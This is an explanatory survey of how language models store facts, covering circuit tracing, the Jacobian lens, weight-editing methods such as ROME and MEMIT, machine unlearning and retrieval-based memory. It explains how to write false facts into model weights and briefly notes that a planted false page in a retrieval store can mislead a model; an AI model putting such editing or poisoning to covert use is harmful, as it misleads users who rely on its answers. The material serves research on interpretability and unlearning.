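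In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward layers. They substituted it for the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer language model to build a *replacement model*. For a given prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns fixed, so that the direct effect of one feature on another was a simple multiplication. They then drew an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are active features and whose links show how much one feature contributes to another.

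Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin". The graph also had a direct route from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, the model answered "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B.

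*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a medical example from the same study. The prompt was about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea, and Claude had to suggest another symptom to ask about. The graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition, although the prompt didn't name it. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of an alternative diagnosis.

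Such a graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to check that it also describes the original. One check is to run both models on the same text and compare their next tokens. Knowledge Atlas' unofficial summary, *Circuit Tracing*, reports that the largest replacement model, which replaces every feed-forward layer, chose the same top token as the original for 50% of prompts.

To study a single prompt, researchers correct these errors by adding the difference between each layer's true output and the transcoder's prediction. This guarantees that the corrected model gives exactly the original answer. The corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which have no interpretation. If the Texas feature receives 3 units of input from the Dallas feature, 1 from a feature for states, and 1 from error nodes, the graph leaves a fifth of that input unexplained.

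The strongest check is to change features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Texas and California features. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are successes rather than a representative sample.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes how a graph can predict the right answer but misrepresent how the model reached it. Suppose the model recalls Texas from Dallas in one layer and Austin from Texas in a later one. In a cross-layer transcoder, a single Dallas feature can write "Texas" to the early output and "Austin" directly to the later one. This needs one active feature instead of two, so a penalty on activity favors it. The outputs stay the same, but the graph no longer shows that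 Austin depends on Texas.

The paper demonstrates this in a toy model with a known circuit. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behavior. In the Dallas case, the Sacramento experiment is good evidence that Texas is a real intermediate step, so that graph deserves more trust than one without such an experiment.

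Other groups have made the method easier to test. Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. An open tool, *circuit-tracer*, builds the graphs and lets users test them by changing features. Interpreting the graphs took a lot of manual work at first, and *ADAG* automates this by grouping related features and describing each group.

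### Reading activity in the model's vocabulary

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) takes a different approach, using the words in a model's vocabulary as the dictionary. Comparing a vector directly with the vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues did, works poorly in early layers, so Gurnee and colleagues correct for the changes that later layers usually make to the vector.

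Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change in a layer's vector *h* affects the final layer's vector, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, *J*, for each layer. Apart from a step that rescales the vector, the score of each word is then

*score = u·J·h*

where *u* is the vector that the model uses for that word at its output. Suppose a small change in one direction makes "Paris" much more likely in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower but has no effect in other contexts. Averaging almost removes that effect. A direction that makes "Paris" somewhat more likely in many contexts keeps its score. The lens thus finds concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't say them now.

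When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

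One word's direction can affect the model's answers about several facts at once. Exchanging the direction for "France" for the one for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The direction resembles a key in a glocal memory, since a simple record of the country gives later layers access to many facts about it, which are stored in those layers' weights. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly.

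These word directions also show that variance is a poor guide to importance. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of vectors formed by adding together a few word directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation in this space accounts for at most 10% of its variance. For 90 questions with a hidden step, they built a probe for the intermediate concept from averages and split its direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part contained roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and exchanging it for another concept's changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading back into the J-space. A probe can therefore detect a concept well even if most of its direction has little to do with how the model uses the concept in reasoning.

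A concept can also affect the output without going through the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, it wrapped lines at about the right width although no numbers appeared in the lens, which suggests that it tracked line length in some other form. If a word doesn't appear in the lens, that is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the information.

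It is less clear how much ordinary factual recall depends on the J-space. Anthropic's summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve it. When the researchers suppressed the strongest word directions, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. But scores on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku model. The summary is too simple, since recognizing a correct answer may need less of the J-space than producing one.

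Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It has directions only for single tokens, so a multi-token name such as "Eiffel Tower" may appear in pieces or not at all. They also present early methods for longer phrases. Like a list of features, the lens doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. Llama 3.1 8B usually finishes processing the subject of a fact in that part of the network. If Claude does too, the lens can't read some of the layers that matter most for recall.

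The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't examine in the same way. But the method also works on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. Other recent methods translate activations into whole sentences, which can express relations between concepts. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods require much more computation and may produce descriptions that the activations don't support.

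### Splitting the weights themselves

All these methods describe what happens while a model processes a text. To find where it stores something between uses, researchers would have to split its weights in a similar way. In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, which looks for a set of components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the model should need only a few of them for any one input.

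The eight-unit Hopfield network already decomposes this way, into the products from pattern A and those from pattern B. An engineer who found these two components could remove B without needing a separate copy of it. Finding the components of a trained language model is harder, because nobody knows in advance how many there are or what each should do.

The method worked in toy networks whose structure the researchers knew, but it took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which divides each weight matrix into simpler pieces and learns which ones are necessary for a given input. This method worked in somewhat larger toy networks and was less sensitive to its settings. Neither paper isolated the location of the Eiffel Tower, or any comparable fact, in the weights of a large language model.

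## Changing and deleting a stored fact

Since 2022, engineers have had methods that can make a language model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing the weights in one or a few layers. These methods take a few seconds and don't require engineers to first isolate, within the weights, the fact that the tower is in Paris. The change often fails to carry over to related questions, and a long series of such changes can ruin the model. Deleting a fact so that nobody can recover it has proved even harder.

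### Four tests of an edit

Suppose an engineer wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A good edit passes four tests:

1. *Efficacy*: The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".
2. *Generalization*: It gives the same answer to a reworded question, such as "Which city do people visit to climb the Eiffel Tower?"
3. *Specificity*: Unrelated facts stay as they were. The Louvre is still in Paris, and the tower is still made of iron.
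4. *Ripple effects*: Facts that depend on the location change with it, so the tower is now in Italy.

A model that answered "Rome" to every question would pass the first two tests perfectly. To catch such a model, Meng and colleagues combined the first three tests into one score, the harmonic mean, which is low if any one result is low. They also built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. When they trained one layer of GPT-J on such statements in the ordinary way, the model scored 100% for efficacy, 96.6% for generalization and 10.3% for specificity. These scores average 69%, but their harmonic mean is 25.5%.

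CounterFact's first test is lenient. An edit passes if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one, so changing "Paris" to "Rome" would count as a success with "Rome" at 2% and "Paris" at 1%, even if the model's top answer was "London". CounterFact's scores also leave out ripple effects, which are the changes to related facts that should follow from an edit.

### Writing Rome into one layer

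Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (*rank-one model editing*), relies on their view of a layer's second weight matrix, *W*, as a shared table of keys and values. Let the columns of *K* be the existing keys and the columns of *V* their values. ROME assumes that training found the *W* that fits them with the smallest squared error, which satisfies

*W·K·Kᵀ = V·Kᵀ*

The engineer wants a new matrix, *Ŵ*, that returns a new value *v* for the tower's key *k* and otherwise keeps the error as small as possible. The condition *Ŵ·k = v* adds one term to the equation:

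*Ŵ·K·Kᵀ = V·Kᵀ + Λ·kᵀ*

Here *Λ* is a vector that measures how hard the new condition pulls on the solution. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes *V*. Writing *C* for *K·Kᵀ* then gives

*Ŵ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹·k)ᵀ*

and substituting this into *Ŵ·k = v* gives

*Λ = (v − W·k) / (kᵀ·C⁻¹·k)*

The numerator is the difference between the value the engineer wants and the value the layer returns now. *V* no longer appears in the formula, so the engineer doesn't need to know what else the layer stores. The update needs only *C*, which describes how the layer's keys overlap. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from Wikipedia text.

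A layer with two inputs and one output shows why *C* matters. An output of 1 means Paris and −1 means Rome. The Louvre's key is (1, 0), the tower's is (0.6, 0.8), and the weights are (1, 0.5), so both buildings start at 1. The simplest way to move the tower is to change the weights along its own key, but the two keys overlap:

| Change to the weights | Output for the tower | Output for the Louvre |
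|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Along the tower's key: (−1.2, −1.6) | −1 | −0.2 |
| ROME: (0, −2.5) | −1 | 1 |

The simple change also shifts the Louvre's stored location toward Rome. ROME avoids this by multiplying by *C⁻¹*, which turns the change away from directions that other keys use. Suppose the layer also stores Notre-Dame, with the key (0.8, 0.6). Any change would then alter the stored location of the Louvre, Notre-Dame or both. In a layer this full, an edit has to damage some other facts, and ROME minimizes the total damage.

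In a real model, the key is the pattern of neuron activity at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over about 50 short random texts that end with the name. To find the new value, Meng and colleagues searched for an output vector that would make the model produce "Rome". They penalized changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that it would still describe the tower as a tower.

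For single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for generalization and 75.4% for specificity. Specificity was 78.1% before editing. Editing through knowledge neurons scored 28.7% for efficacy, slightly above the unedited model's 22.2%. ROME's edits work in only one direction. After an edit changes the tower's location to Rome, the tower still doesn't appear in the model's output when someone asks for Rome's landmarks, so that takes a second edit.

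The change is "rank one" because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector. It can alter almost every weight in the layer, but in a regular pattern. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify which layer and which kind of fact somebody has edited, so the edit can be easier to locate than the fact it replaced.

### Thousands of edits

An engineer who wants to update a model after an election or a change of borders has many facts to change. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which makes thousands of changes at once. If the columns of *K₁* are the keys to edit, and the columns of *R* are the differences between the desired values and the current ones, the change to a layer is

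*Δ = R·K₁ᵀ·(C₀ + K₁·K₁ᵀ)⁻¹*

where *C₀* is *C* multiplied by a setting that determines how much the old memories count.

ROME requires the exact new value, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between old and new values. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between their objectives. In the two-input layer with only the Louvre and the tower, the old memories include the tower's location in Paris. If that memory has the same weight as the new one, MEMIT changes the tower's value from 1 to 0, halfway to Rome.

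MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). The first layer contributes a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on, until the last is updated to supply the rest. MEMIT remeasures the remainder after each step, so later layers can make up for earlier shortfalls.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J. MEMIT scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for generalization and 73.7% for specificity. Specificity was 83.5% before editing. ROME, which had to make the edits one after another, scored about 50% on all three, and its performance had begun to decline at 32 edits. Each test compares two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

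Damage from successive edits adds up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied CounterFact edits to GPT-J one at a time, using either ROME or MEMIT. With both methods, the model's answers about neighboring subjects got steadily worse, it forgot some earlier edits, and it eventually collapsed. With MEMIT, the model forgot about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME, and a single bad edit was less likely to break it.

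Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent it by restricting where edits can go. The *null space* of a set of keys contains every change to the weights that has no effect on those keys. If the engineer protects only the Louvre, whose key is (1, 0), the null space consists of changes to the second weight, because the Louvre's key multiplies that weight by zero. AlphaEdit uses a matrix *P* to project each edit onto the null space:

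*(W + Δ·P)·K₀ = W·K₀*

where *K₀* contains the protected keys. The method can then concentrate on the new facts, with an extra term that protects earlier edits.

Protecting Notre-Dame as well would leave the two-input layer with no null space, so no edit would be possible. Real layers have thousands of inputs but far more facts to protect. Fang and colleagues estimated the keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treated a direction as free if those keys' use of it measured below 0.01. The guarantee is therefore approximate for the sampled facts and doesn't extend to facts whose keys lie in other directions.

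They then applied 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in sequence:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did much better than the older methods on all three tests. Specificity still fell by about a quarter, even though the method was designed to protect other facts. On a second dataset, after editing with ROME, the model was correct on only 2% of the facts it was supposed to learn, compared with 37% with no edits.

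*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.1 8B and also found that all of them eventually got worse as edits accumulated, although the decline began at different points. On one of its tests, even a single ROME edit lowered the score for leaving other knowledge unchanged from 56.7 to 23.4, while raising the score for applying the new knowledge to related questions from 7.1 to 17.4.

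### The country the tower is in

To find out whether edited language models update dependent facts, as a knowledge base with the right rules can, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits. It covers facts up to two steps away from the edit and has six kinds of question. For the tower's move, five of them might look like this:

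| Kind of question | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
| A fact about the new value | Which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city? | The Tiber |
| A fact that leads to the subject | In which city is Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower? | Rome |
| Another name for the subject | Where is La Tour Eiffel? | Rome |
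| A fact that should not change | What is the Eiffel Tower made of? | Iron |

The sixth kind applies to relations with several values. For example, if an engineer adds a sibling to a person's record, the model should still name the other siblings.

Cohen and colleagues tested the editing methods under favorable conditions, counting only edits that had worked and questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%, depending on the model and method. Accuracy was at least 86.8% when questions used another name for the subject, but much lower when they asked about the edit's logical consequences, especially for popular subjects. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. The Eiffel Tower is a popular subject, and a model probably knows many facts that depend on its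 location.

When an edit fails, the model usually stops giving the old answer anyway. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to a Llama model, the model gave the old answer in 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. Such a model might still answer "France" when asked which country the tower is in, but it is more likely to reply that the country is unknown or to name a third one.

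Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing any weights. For the same Llama model, a prompt beginning "Imagine that" followed by the new fact raised average accuracy on the random subjects from 48.7% to 82.5%. The model could therefore often work out the consequences of a fact in its prompt, so the weakness lay in how ROME had put the fact into the weights. This fix is temporary, because the model returns to its old answer when the text is removed.

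Part of the problem may be that a model's facts overlap in ways unrelated to logic. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" for unwanted changes and attributes them mainly to correlations among the model's internal vectors. In the two-input layer, the Louvre's key overlaps with the tower's, so the simple edit also changes the Louvre's location, which should stay the same. The keys for France and Italy may hardly overlap with the tower's, so the facts that should change don't.

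The difficulty persists in newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* ran 100 edits of popular subjects from RippleEdits on a Llama 3 model, a Qwen2.5 model and two diffusion models. Accuracy on other facts about the edited subject was 41% to 65% for the Llama and Qwen models and 51% to 73% for the diffusion models. These ranges come from different subsets of the edits, some with as few as 18, so they don't establish that diffusion models are better.

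Even the first two tests look worse when the conditions are closer to real use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) scored the same single edits with the usual tests and with more realistic ones. For ROME edits to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the share of edits that gave the right new answer was:

| Dataset | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 99.6% | 83.6% |
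| zsRE | 96.4% | 74.1% |
| QAEdit | 95.5% | 58.5% |

On reworded QAEdit questions, the score fell from 74.4% to 41.1%. The usual test gives similar results for all three datasets, so the questions alone can't explain the drop. Usual tests often give the model the correct beginning of an answer before checking the next token, which prevents one mistake from leading to another, but a model answering a user's question doesn't get this help.

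### Editing where the fact isn't stored

ROME's edits generalized best in roughly the same middle layers to which Meng and colleagues had traced recall. This seemed to confirm that models store facts there, but both results were averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing a particular fact shows which layer to edit to change it.

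"Does Localization Inform Editing?" compared causal tracing with editing on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For each fact, the study measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME to write in a false answer at each of those layers. If tracing located the fact, edits should have worked best at the layers with the strongest effects. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

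The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. An engineer who always edited a layer that works well on average would therefore gain almost nothing from tracing each fact first.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds because ROME raised the probability of the false answer by more than 96% of the possible amount at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Much of the variation may therefore be the difference between the last layer and the others. But they got similar results with other editing methods, with GPT-2 XL, and with scores for generalization and specificity. They also tried variants of the task, including erasing the true answer instead of replacing it. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, and that was in an artificial task where they trained the model to give the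 right answer even when noise had corrupted the subject's name, as it does in tracing.

Editing a layer that doesn't store a fact can still change the model's answer, because all layers add to the same residual stream. Suppose records in layers 10 and 18 add 3 and 2 points to the score for "Paris". If an edit in layer 6 adds 7 points to the score for "Rome", then "Rome" outscores "Paris" 7 to 5, although both Paris records are intact. Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, in which many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They acknowledge a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

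If this explanation is right, it may also account for some of the missing ripple effects. ROME's edit responds to a key formed at the tower's name. A question that leads the model to the tower by another route may activate the records in layers 10 and 18 without activating the edit, so the model will still answer "Paris". Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have a second route through the model, which makes this more plausible, though they didn't test edited models.

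Tracing was arguably still useful, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues agree. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information while it answers, and editing shows where an engineer can best intervene to change the answer. The two results are compatible, so a successful edit is only weak evidence about where a fact was stored. Their experiments used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

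The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants a different answer, but it matters a great deal for removing the old information.

### Silence and removal

Researchers call deletion from a trained model *machine unlearning*. Under the standard definition, as stated in *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), the model must behave as if it had never seen certain training data. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, but for a large language model this is far too expensive to do for each request. It also requires finding all the relevant data, which for the Eiffel Tower's location would mean thousands of pages.

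Most methods therefore adjust the existing weights. They use a *forget set* of text to remove and a *retain set* of text whose knowledge the model should keep. One common method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making the text less likely with each step. Gradient ascent would damage much else that the model has learned without simultaneous training on the retain set. Other methods train the model to give random answers about the forget set or to prefer a refusal.

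All of these methods reward the model for not producing the information, and a model can do that while still storing it. In the example with records in layers 10 and 18, a late layer could subtract 6 points from "Paris" whenever someone asks about the tower. The model would stop answering "Paris", but both records would remain.

As in a symbolic system, deleting one statement may also not be enough. If the model still contains the facts that the tower stands on the Champ de Mars and that the Champ de Mars is in Paris, it can infer the tower's location again.

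### Retraining as a test

Researchers can distinguish hidden information from deleted information by retraining the model on part of what it was supposed to forget and checking whether the rest comes back. Deeb and Roger (2024) used such tests in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

Suppose a model stores the locations of ten landmarks, each as a separate record with a strength of 1. A single shared weight, the gate, multiplies all ten records and also starts at 1. An engineer could silence the model in two ways:

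| | Gate | Each record | Output for every landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Close the gate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Erase the records | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two altered models give identical answers. A tester then retrains each model in small steps on five of the landmarks until it gets those five right. In the model with the closed gate, retraining reopens the gate to about 0.92, so the other five landmarks return at 92% of their original strength, although they were not in the retraining data. In the model with erased records, the other five stay at zero. Hinton and colleagues saw a similar recovery in 1986, when retraining a damaged network on some words restored others.

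The test works only if the retraining doesn't accidentally teach the missing facts. Learning that the Louvre is in Paris doesn't reveal where an obscure sculptor was born, but it might encourage a model to guess "Paris" for other landmarks. A useful control is to give the same retraining to a model that never learned any of the facts. If that model does equally well on the missing facts, their return in the first model is not evidence that it had kept them.

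Recovery beyond the control's level is good evidence that the information remained in the weights. Failure to recover it is weaker evidence that it was removed, because different text or longer training might have succeeded. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the recovery to the syntax of the retraining text. If that is right, a developer who later trains the model on harmless text could unintentionally bring back forgotten material.

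Researchers have run such tests on many methods. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retraining has often brought back supposedly forgotten knowledge, whether the retraining text came from the forget set or was only related to it. Later researchers also found that an early attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books had left traces of them.

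### Unlearning in 2026

Much of the evidence comes from facts that researchers have added to a model. In the TOFU benchmark, they train a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors, apply an unlearning method to some of them, and compare the result with a model that was never trained on those authors. Real facts lack this control because nobody has, for example, a second copy of a large model trained on the same data without the text about the Eiffel Tower.

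A disadvantage of testing on recently added facts is that they may be stored differently from those a model learned over its whole training. A method that removes an invented author might therefore fail on a famous building that appeared in thousands of training contexts. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that the extra training used to add facts also changes the model's original knowledge. Other benchmarks use real material. MUSE tests whether a model retains the wording and the content of books and news articles, and WMDP uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biological weapons.

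The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that selective forgetting is possible, but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness, and that the field still lacks clear evaluation standards. A second survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), finds that reported success depends on how researchers define the target, which other data they keep, and which recovery tests they run. Two papers can therefore report very different results for the same method and both be correct.

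Xu and colleagues also examine systems that combine a model with a document store, a memory of past conversations or other tools. Even if an engineer removed the tower's location from the weights completely, the system could still find it in a saved conversation, and the next round of training could put it back into the weights. They conclude that tests of the model alone can't establish that the information is gone from the whole system or will stay gone after an update. Some researchers try to make removal easier by training networks to confine chosen knowledge to parts that engineers can later take out.

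## Neural networks built to store knowledge locally

Deleting a fact from a trained language model is hard partly because training stores the fact wherever doing so reduces errors. Engineers can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding in advance where the network will store certain knowledge. Some designs give the network a store with separate entries, while others restrict which of the network's weights can store which knowledge. Both make deletion easier, but only if the same knowledge isn't stored elsewhere.

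### Documents beside the network

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to a user's question in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. An engineer can add a fact by adding a document, and remove it by deleting every document that states or implies it. An inspector can read the whole collection and see which passages the model received.

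*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that RAG leaves the model's own factual knowledge in its weights. If an engineer deletes every page about the Eiffel Tower from the retrieval database, the model can still place the tower in Paris.

RAG's effect on accuracy depends on the task. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) gave a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights the four most relevant Wikipedia articles for each prompt. Its score for completing short factual statements rose from 28.4% to 75.8%, but its score for factual accuracy when writing biographies rose only from 15.2% to 20.1%. The researchers observed that small models often struggle to use retrieved text and that irrelevant parts can distract them.

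A *nearest-neighbor language model* consults its store at every word. For each position in a collection of text, the store holds the network's activation vector as a key and the next word as a value, so three billion tokens of text need three billion entries. The system finds the keys closest to the network's current vector and converts their values into probabilities. It then mixes these with the network's own:

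*p = λ·p_store + (1 − λ)·p_network*

The setting *λ* determines how much the store contributes to the final prediction. An engineer can delete all the entries from one document, but this doesn't change the network's own prediction.

### When the store and the weights disagree

Suppose an engineer changes the tower's location to Rome throughout the store, but the network alone gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Rome" 2%. If *λ* is 0.25 and every retrieved entry says "Rome", the mixture gives "Rome" 26.5% and "Paris" 67.5%, so the model still answers "Paris". It answers "Rome" only if *λ* is above about 0.47, but that would also give the store nearly half the influence on every other word, even when its closest entries are irrelevant.

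RAG has no such setting. The retrieved passage and the weights both affect the answer, and how much each counts depends on how the model has learned to use its prompt. Cohen and colleagues found that a prompt beginning "Imagine that" could often get a model to reason from a fact that contradicted its weights. But that wording is an instruction to accept the fact, while a retrieved passage may just state it, perhaps alongside another that contradicts it.

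When a document in the store contradicts the model's weights, the model should follow the document if the weights are out of date, but not if somebody has planted a false page in the store.

An inspector can test whether an answer came from the passage or the weights by changing the passage. If both contain the answer "Paris", it could have come from either. The inspector can replace "Paris" in the passage with "Milan" and ask again. An answer of "Milan" shows that the passage can determine the answer, while "Paris" suggests that the model used its weights instead. Removing the passage then shows what the model answers without it.

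### Keeping facts out of the weights

These conflicts wouldn't arise if the network had never learned the fact. Zhao and colleagues designed what they now call a *limited-memory language model* to avoid learning facts that fit into triples. They used GPT-4o to mark such facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model to mark them in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million triples.

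In the marked text, a lookup for (Eiffel Tower, located in) comes just before "Paris". Training skips the model's predictions of the returned value, so it doesn't reward memorizing "Paris" there. The model still learns to write the lookup and to continue the sentence after the value is returned. When someone uses the model, a program compares each lookup the model writes with those in the database and returns the value of the closest match, or nothing if the similarity is below 0.6.

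A model of this kind with 382 million weights scored 31.9% for factual accuracy in biographies, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Writing the lookups adds tokens, so both training and use take more compute.

An engineer can delete a fact by deleting its row. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, the benchmark with fictitious authors. After they deleted the rows for 5% of the data, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model's answers about those authors from the answers of a model that had never learned about them. The edited model's other abilities were unaffected. However, because matching is approximate, a lookup for a deleted row may find a similar one. For example, if the row for the Eiffel Tower were deleted, the program might return "Las Vegas" from the row for the replica there.

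In Co-LMLM, Feldman and colleagues replaced the written lookup with a vector. When the model needs a fact, it produces a special marker, and its activation vector at that point becomes the query. The program inserts the best-matching text from the store, and the model continues. Each lookup takes one extra step instead of a whole written query, and it isn't limited to triples. The store had about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, and 2.2 billion when the researchers added other web pages.

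The new store is harder to search by hand. An entry's value may be just the word "Paris", while the fact that it concerns the Eiffel Tower is encoded in a vector that nobody can read directly. Each entry links to its source document, which helps, but every marked mention of the fact has its own entry. An engineer who wants to delete the tower's location has to find all of these entries among the many others whose value is "Paris".

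To test what remained in the weights, Feldman and colleagues prevented the model from using its store. These are the scores for their version with 360 million weights, trained on web text:

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without its store |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general questions) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (less well-known subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
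| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

They conclude from the drop in the last column that the design moves factual knowledge out of the weights. The drop shows that the model relies on its store, but comparing it with the ordinary model is a better measure of what it still knows. Without its store, Co-LMLM kept about half of the ordinary model's score on TriviaQA and two thirds on T-REx. It scored almost the same as the ordinary model on PopQA and wrote more accurate biographies. Some of its correct answers may be guesses, but the test may also have missed some of its knowledge, because Co-LMLM had never learned to write facts without lookups. A stricter test would be to retrain it on some facts without the store and check whether others return.

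Facts can reach the weights because the marking is imperfect. If a later sentence calls the tower "the Paris landmark" and nobody marks "Paris", the network learns the location through ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the network.

Conflicts seem to be a minor problem for Co-LMLM, however. Most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, and it rarely misused a correct one. Feldman and colleagues also report that it scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But SimpleQA tests what models know from their weights, and Co-LMLM gained its advantage from a database, so the scores are a poor comparison of the two networks.

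### Lookup tables inside the network

A *memory layer* puts the store inside the network, in place of a feed-forward layer. Like a feed-forward layer, it works with keys and values, but it has far more entries and uses only a few for each token. It compares a query vector, computed from the current activations, with all the keys and combines the values of the best matches. Training sets both the keys and the values, so engineers don't decide what an entry contains.

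Comparing the query with every key would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by building each key from two halves. With 1,024 options for each half, there are about a million possible keys, each with its own value. The layer first compares each half of the query with the 1,024 options for that half, which takes 2,048 comparisons instead of about a million. It then adds the best scores from the two halves to find the best complete keys.

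In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) added up to 64 million entries, with 128 billion weights, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Its TriviaQA score rose from 32.6 to 62.1, close to the 64.0 of a Llama 2 model trained with ten times as much computation. But the enlarged model had about 20 times as many weights as that Llama model, so it saved computation but needed more storage. The researchers also found that sharing one pool of entries among three layers worked best, and that replacing more feed-forward layers made the model worse.

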